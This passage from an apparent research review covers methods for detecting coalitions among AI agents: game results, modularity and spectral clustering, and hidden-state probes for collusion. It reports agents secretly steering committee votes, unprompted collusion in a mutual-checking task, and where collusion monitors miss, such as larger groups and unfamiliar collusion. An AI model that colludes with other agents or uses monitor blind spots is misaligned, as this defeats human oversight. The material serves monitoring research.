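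Loyalty didn't prevent an agent from winning either. In 82 games that each included one person, people kept 65.4% of their agreements and won 41.5% of the time. From the same starting positions, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 77.7% and won 44.6%. The agents as a whole kept 70.2% of their agreements, which is not significantly different from the figure for people (p = 0.43). O'Neill and colleagues describe people as significantly less reliable partners than the agents, but this is true only of the comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

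### Defection and votes without alliances

A group can also stop cooperating without anyone betraying an ally. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, had three agents play ten rounds of a public-goods game. In each round, an agent either keeps 10 points or puts them in a pool, which the program multiplies by r and divides equally among all three. If k agents contribute, a contributor's payoff is

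10rk/3 − 10

With r = 2, each agent gains 10 points if everyone contributes. But an agent gets back only 6.67 of the 10 points it puts in, so it always does better by keeping them.

Agents running on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large contributed less as the game went on, and their choices became more alike. By the last rounds, the agents in most groups had all stopped contributing. They had not formed a coalition against anyone, because two agents cannot keep the third from sharing the pool. All three also knew which round was last, so each had the same reason to stop.

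Elimination games give agents a stronger reason to take sides. In Murphy's *Agent Island* (2026), seven agents with anonymous names talk in pairs and vote one player out in each of five rounds. The eliminated players then choose the winner from the last two. Over 999 games with 49 models, GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games (45%), compared with the 14% expected by chance.

In the final vote, agents were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support a finalist from their own model's developer. The effect was largest for OpenAI models (15.7 points) and not significant for Anthropic's (3.7 points). Because the names were anonymous, the effect may occur because models from one developer find the same kind of speech convincing, rather than because of loyalty.

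Murphy counted wins and votes but not alliances or betrayals. The published logs include the private conversations, so researchers could check how often an agent voted out a player it had promised to protect, and whether agents that broke such promises lost votes in the final.

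## Detecting groups from behaviour and from internal states

When no agent has declared an alliance, researchers have to infer from data which agents belong together. They can use behaviour, such as who replies to whom or who votes alike, or hidden states, which are the activations a neural network computes while it processes its input. They usually turn either kind of data into a graph, with agents as nodes and edges that show how closely two agents are tied, and then look for clusters.

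### Replies, votes and modularity

The meaning of a cluster depends on how the graph's edges are defined. In its graph of Moltbook, *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) draws an edge from each commenter to the post's author and from each replier to the comment's author, so a cluster contains agents that address one another. Del Giudice and colleagues' clusters contained agents whose votes agreed, and a graph linking agents with similar habits would recover Mori and Johnson's "tribes".

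Minimising the number of edges between groups doesn't work as a way to find clusters. Putting every agent in one group cuts no edges at all, as Newman points out in *Modularity and community structure in networks*. Modularity instead compares the edges inside groups with the number that chance would put there:

Q = (1/2m) Σ<sub>ij</sub> (A<sub>ij</sub> − k<sub>i</sub>k<sub>j</sub>/2m) δ<sub>ij</sub>

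Here A<sub>ij</sub> is the number of edges between agents i and j, k<sub>i</sub> is the number of edges agent i has, and m is the number of edges in the graph. The symbol δ<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if the two agents are in the same group and 0 otherwise. If edges were placed at random but each agent kept the same number, i and j would share k<sub>i</sub>k<sub>j</sub>/2m edges on average.

Suppose agents A, B and C all exchange messages with one another, D, E and F do the same, and C also exchanges messages with D. If an edge joins each pair that exchanges messages, six of the seven edges lie inside the two trios. Each trio has half of all the edge ends, so we would expect a quarter of the edges to fall inside each by chance, or half in total. The modularity is the actual share minus the expected share, 6/7 − 1/2 = 0.357. Moving C into the other group lowers it to 0.122, and putting all six agents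 in one group gives 0.

Newman's method for finding a good division puts the terms in brackets into a matrix and calculates its leading eigenvector, which has one number for each agent. Agents with positive numbers form one group and the rest form the other. The method then tries to divide each group again, and leaves a group whole if no division would raise the modularity. Newman tested this on friendships in a university karate club that later split over a dispute, and the division matched the two factions exactly.

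Positive modularity does not guarantee that groups exist. If six agents sit in a ring and talk only to their neighbours, cutting the ring into two runs of three scores 4/6 − 1/2 = 0.167. Three different cuts give this score, and the choice among them is arbitrary. Researchers can guard against this by comparing the best score with the best scores of randomly rewired graphs, and by checking whether the same groups reappear when they leave out some of the data.

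Modularity also depends heavily on the choice of graph. *Let There Be Claws* reports four modularity values for the same twelve days on Moltbook. The first three come from graphs in which an edge joins two agents that posted in the same submolt.

| Graph | Agents | Communities | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 agents with the strongest ties | 100 | 5 | 0.39 |
| Without submolts of more than 100 members | 804 | 99 | 0.90 |
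| Strongest 10% of ties | 9,999 | 79 | 0.653 |
| Comments on other agents' posts | 14,067 | 56 | 0.299 |

The highest value is the least informative because about 88% of posting agents used only one submolt, so removing the large submolts leaves many small, separate groups. The 99 communities probably correspond to the small submolts, and agents in the same submolt may never have replied to one another. The comment graph is better evidence of contact, and 70% of its edges ran between communities.

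The last two values also come from a different formula, which multiplies the chance term by a resolution parameter of 2 to favour smaller groups. With this parameter, the two trios above would score 6/7 − 1 = −0.143 instead of 0.357. Modularity values are comparable only if the graph and the resolution are the same.

One of the five communities in the first graph was made up of 14 accounts promoting the cryptocurrency Nano. Nearly all of them shared submolts with one another. They may have coordinated, but one owner could equally have set up all 14 with the same instructions.

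### Agreements in Diplomacy messages

A reply graph shows that two agents talked but not what they agreed to do. Kulkarni, Liu and colleagues tried to recover agreements from the private messages in 140 online Diplomacy games (*Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions*, 2025). The players were people, but the same approach could apply to language-model agents.

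Kulkarni and colleagues draw a separate edge for each agreement instead of dividing the players into groups, because France might make a deal with England about one army and with Germany about another. Each agreement covers one unit from each player and the order that each unit will receive. The edge's weight is an estimate of how likely both players are to keep the agreement.

To find agreements between two Diplomacy players, the researchers had GPT-4o list the places the players mentioned. They also used a smaller model from CICERO, Meta's Diplomacy-playing system, to predict each unit's next order with and without the conversation. If the conversation raises the probability of an order from 10% to 80%, for instance, the players have probably agreed on it. A classifier then used these changes to decide whether the players had agreed, considering only units whose moves involved a place they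 had mentioned.

Kulkarni and colleagues labelled five games by hand and tested the methods on a fifth of the cases. Agreements appeared in only 2.6% of all combinations of a turn, two players and a unit.

| Method | Detected agreements that were real | Real agreements detected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 26% | 47% |
| Predicted orders alone | 43% | 45% |
| Both combined | 63% | 48% |

Combining the two sources removed many false alarms, but the method still missed about half of the agreements.

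A second stage estimated which agreements the players would keep. Each player's score for an agreement is its strategic value to that player multiplied by the apparent likelihood that the other player will keep it, and the edge weight is the product of the two scores. The researchers ranked each detected agreement against alternatives with different orders for the same units. Kept agreements ranked first in 74% of cases, and broken agreements ranked first in 26%. Strategic value alone did not distinguish kept agreements from broken ones.

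Part of this success may come from predicting moves. The score uses CICERO's predictions of the players' next orders, and an agreement counts as kept when the player gives the agreed order. If the first stage mistakes an ordinary move for an agreement, the player will seem to keep it by making a move they had already planned. Testing the predicted orders without the strategic values would show how much the rest of the score adds.

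### From hidden states to a split

Because similar behaviour is weak evidence of a coalition, Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, propose looking at hidden states instead. They define a coalition as a subgroup whose members' hidden states depend on one another more than on those of the rest. Their method has five steps:

1. Run the agents on many inputs and record each agent's hidden state every time.
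2. Estimate the mutual information between every two agents. The program sorts activations into eight bins, measures the mutual information between randomly chosen neurons of the two agents, and averages the results. This gives a symmetric matrix M with zeros on the diagonal.
3. Add up each row of M to get the agent's degree, put the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix D, and compute the normalised Laplacian L = I − D<sup>−1/2</sup> M D<sup>−1/2</sup>.
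4. Find the eigenvector for the second-smallest eigenvalue of L, known as the Fiedler vector. Agents with negative entries form one group and the others form the second.
5. Repeat the procedure inside each group, and stop when a split is too small, too weak or unstable.

The sign of the Fiedler vector is informative because of what the vector minimises. When all agents have the same degree, it assigns each agent a number x<sub>i</sub> so as to make

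Σ<sub>i&lt;j</sub> M<sub>ij</sub> (x<sub>i</sub> − x<sub>j</sub>)²

as small as possible, given that the numbers add up to zero and have a fixed overall size. Strongly coupled agents get similar numbers, and the change from positive to negative falls where the coupling is weakest.

Suppose agents A and B share 0.5 bits of mutual information, C and D also share 0.5, and every other pair shares 0.1. Each agent's degree is 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.7. Assigning 1 to A and B and −1 to C and D makes the weighted sum of squared differences 4 × 0.1 × 2² = 1.6. Grouping A with C and B with D instead gives 4.8, so the Fiedler vector separates A and B from C and D. The second eigenvalue is the smaller sum divided by the total degree, 1.6 / 2.8 = 0.571.

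Berg and colleagues measure the quality of a split with two numbers. The within/across ratio is the average mutual information inside the groups divided by the average between them, which is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 in the example. The cross-cut share is the fraction of all pairwise mutual information that is between the groups, here 0.4 / 1.4 = 0.286.

If all pairs of agents had the same mutual information, the ratio would be 1. The cross-cut share would be 0.667, because any division of the four agents into two groups of two separates four of the six pairs. The program would still return a split, but an arbitrary one, whereas Newman's method would leave the graph undivided. Researchers therefore have to check that the ratio is clearly above 1 or that repeated runs return the same split.

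### Twelve trained networks

Berg and colleagues first tested the method on small neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions. Twelve of these agents formed three groups of four, and each group contained two pairs. In every round, an agent received a code for its identity, a target shared by its group and a target shared by its pair, and chose one of four actions. It earned more when other members of its group chose the same action, with a bonus for matching its partner.

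The researchers trained the agents five times with different random seeds. In four runs, the first split separated one group from the other two without dividing any group. In the other run, it misplaced one agent. Further splits recovered all six pairs in every run.

In another experiment, two agents swapped groups partway through training. The average reward dipped briefly, then returned to its earlier level. Both agents' mutual information shifted towards their new groups, and the method correctly identified the new groups in all five runs.

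The control experiment used twelve agents in three groups of four. The researchers gave each group a fixed rule and trained each agent separately to imitate it. Members of a group then agreed in 98.4% of cases when they saw the same input, and clustering their actions recovered the three groups perfectly. The researchers also measured hidden states while giving each agent its own random input. The within/across ratio was 1.01, and the split isolated none of the groups. When they gave the same agents shared inputs, the three groups reappeared in the matrix.

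Berg and colleagues conclude that their method detects real coupling and not just similar behaviour. However, the control also reveals a problem with the positive results, because the agents in those experiments did share inputs. Partners saw two common targets, other members of a group saw one, and agents in different groups saw none. If the targets were independent and uniform over four values, and the hidden states encoded them perfectly, these pairs would share 4, 2 and 0 bits respectively.

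The shared targets must account for all of the mutual information. When training pauses for a measurement, each network's hidden state depends only on its current input and the agents exchange no messages, so two networks can share information only if their inputs do. Untrained networks with the same inputs would probably produce a similar pattern. Shared targets also explain the group exchange if the two agents' targets changed along with their groups, as the design implies.

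For the same reason, the control could not have revealed a coalition. Separate networks that receive independent inputs and exchange no messages have zero mutual information, even if they trained together for the same reward. The measured ratio of 1.01 shows that the estimation errors were about the same for every pair.

A more convincing test would let agents exchange messages while each receives its own independent input. Any mutual information above the estimation error would then have to come from the messages, and researchers could confirm this by blocking the messages in half of the runs. Without such a test, we can say only that the method identifies agents that draw on a common source of information. That could still help someone who monitors a system and knows which inputs the agents share, because they could look for groups that those inputs don't explain.

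### Four names in one model's text

In the second part of the study, Berg and colleagues gave short texts about Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave to a single copy of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, so no agents interacted. They took the hidden states at the four names, halfway through the model's layers, and treated each name as an agent. They used 200 differently worded texts for each condition, shuffled which name filled which role, and repeated everything with five sets of texts.

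| Description in the text | Split | Within/across ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Two named teams | Matched the teams in 5 of 5 sets | 1.086 |
| One team of four | Matched the same division in 1 of 5 | 1.004 |
| Two pairs that work together, no team names | Matched the pairs in 5 of 5 | 1.075 |
| Four people who all work together | Matched the same division in 0 of 5 | 1.009 |
| Team names that conflict with who works together | Followed the team names in 5 of 5 | 1.15 |
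| The same work without team names | Followed the work in 5 of 5 | 1.19 |

When a text reassigned people to new teams, the split followed the new teams in all five sets. When team names and described interactions conflicted, the split followed the names.

The ratios are small. A ratio of 1.086 lowers the cross-cut share only from 0.667 to 0.648, a change that would be hard to detect from this share alone. The evidence is that the split was right all five times. Four names can be divided into two pairs in three ways, so five random choices would all be right with a probability of 1/243. The split also shows who belongs with whom, whereas the total mutual information was nearly the same whether the model followed the team names or the work.

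Two features of the measurement push the ratio towards 1. First, each name can fill only one role, so knowing who fills one role rules that name out for the others. This gives each pair of roles up to 0.42 bits of mutual information unrelated to teams. Second, the estimates are biased upwards. With eight bins and 200 texts, two unrelated neurons would appear to share about 0.18 bits on average. Both effects raise the estimates within and between teams about equally, so the underlying ratio is probably higher than the reported one.

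However, none of these graphs contains groups by Newman's criterion. When four nodes form two pairs, modularity is positive only if the mutual information between nodes in the same pair is more than twice that between nodes in different pairs. The criterion is very strict for such a small graph because its chance term includes ties between a node and itself, which this matrix leaves out. Even so, a monitor would reach opposite conclusions from the same data depending on which method it used.

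The position of the names may also matter. In the example texts, teammates' names are close together, as in "Team Alpha consists of Alice and Bob." The model may represent nearby names similarly because they share a context, even if the text doesn't put them on the same team. Listing the names as Alice, Carol, Bob and Dave, and then saying that the first and third form a team, would separate the effect of position from that of team membership.

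Word order could also explain why team names override interactions. The model processes text from left to right, so its hidden state at a name can't reflect anything written later. If the text gave the teams first and the researchers took the hidden state at each name's first mention, the interactions could not have affected the result. Reversing the order of the sentences would test this.

Berg and colleagues themselves warn that a single model's text does not contain coalitions the way a group of interacting agents can. Even when agents do interact, structure in their hidden states may be weak evidence of collaboration. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* examines four agents that pass hidden states to one another instead of text. The agents' roles could be identified almost perfectly from their hidden states. But information about whether an answer was correct was just as strong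 in a single agent working alone, so it came from the underlying model, not the collaboration.

### Probes that compare agents

The spectral method needs no examples of coalitions, but Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, train on labelled examples from their benchmark, NARCBench. In its training scenarios, four agents on a committee discuss two options and vote. In some runs, two of the agents have secret instructions to steer the vote together. The researchers kept only the 36 of 50 runs in which both followed through.

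From these runs they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's hidden state. The probe gives each agent a score that is higher when its activations resemble those of a colluding agent. They then tried five ways to turn the data from four agents into one verdict about the group:

- Peak suspicion takes the highest score.
- Deception split subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest.
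- The asymmetry probe is a classifier that uses the mean, variance and range of the scores, as well as the deception split.
- Sorted concatenation orders the agents by score and gives their full activations to a classifier.
- Activation alignment ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are to one another.

If the four scores are 3.0, 2.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the peak is 3.0 and the split is 2.8 − 0.3 = 2.5. If an unusual topic instead raises every agent's score to about 3, the peak is still about 3 but the split falls to about 0. The split is therefore less sensitive to anything that affects the whole group, but it assumes that exactly two agents collude.

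Rose and colleagues applied the trained detectors without changes to six new kinds of task, including code review, stock recommendations and news writing. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen run with collusion scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Model | Peak suspicion | Deception split | Asymmetry probe | Sorted concatenation | Activation alignment |
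|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.72 |

GPT-OSS produced usable collusion in only three of the six tasks, so its row is based on fewer runs. On a separate card game, the best detector for each model reached 0.99 or 1.00. The transcripts of that game showed few signs of collusion, and a Claude Sonnet monitor that had seen examples from the training scenarios caught only 11 of 20 colluding groups. No detector was best for every model and task, which fits the researchers' theoretical argument that the best test depends on how many agents collude and how strong the signal is in each.

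These results are much better than chance, but ranking groups well on average isn't enough for a practical alarm. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, the best detector for Llama found 38% of the colluding groups in the six new tasks. If 10 of 1,000 groups were colluding, it would catch about four of them and raise about ten false alarms. The true number of false alarms could be higher, because these tasks included only 36 honest runs, and even zero false alarms in 36 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%.

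It is also unclear what the probe detects. The colluding agents had different system prompts from the honest ones, and the researchers recorded the hidden states after the agents had read those prompts. The probe could therefore be responding to the presence of secret instructions, whether or not the agent colludes. Rose and colleagues found that a probe trained to separate two random sets of honest agents performed at chance, which rules out some errors in the procedure but doesn't rule out a response to the secret instructions.

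Most of the detectors don't test for a connection between agents either. Two agents that deceive the group independently could score as high as two partners. Only activation alignment relies solely on comparing agents' activations, and it was the weakest of the five on the new tasks for three of the four models. Runs with two independent deceivers would show whether any of these detectors can recognise a coalition.

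The detectors also transferred poorly to misconduct that nobody had instructed. In one experiment, two Qwen3 agents had to check each other's work over ten rounds, but a software fault prevented them from sending enough of it to check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent did something the researchers counted as collusion. Sorted concatenation reached 0.73 and activation alignment 0.64, while the other three detectors performed at chance. Agents stated a plan to collude in only two of those 229 rounds. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that some of the agents may just have shown poor judgement, and a round with one careless agent doesn't involve a coalition.

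Collusion is also harder to detect in larger groups. With two colluders among eight Qwen3 agents, scores on the new tasks fell to 0.51 for peak suspicion and 0.58 for deception split. Sorted concatenation did best, at 0.64. All five methods remained almost perfect in the card game.

### Data requirements and likely errors

Only those who run the models, either their developer or users of open-weight models, can record hidden states. Behavioural methods need only the logs. The graph methods below can show who influenced whom only if the edges have a direction, and graphs built from pairs of agents can miss synergy among three or more.

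| Method | Data needed | Likely false alarm | Likely miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply graph with modularity | Log of who addressed whom | Agents that happen to use the same forum, or chance clusters in a sparse graph | Partners that communicate elsewhere |
| Agreement graph | Votes or other choices | Agents with the same model, prompt or label | Partners with different roles |
| Agreements in messages (Kulkarni and colleagues) | Private messages, later moves and a model trained on the game | Moves that players would have made anyway | Vague or unspoken deals |
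| Mutual information between hidden states (Berg and colleagues) | Hidden states of all agents over many matched inputs | Agents with shared inputs | Coalitions whose coupling is weak compared with shared background information |
| Probes across agents (Rose and colleagues) | Hidden states and labelled examples of collusion | Agents with unusual instructions, or that deceive alone | Collusion unlike the training examples |
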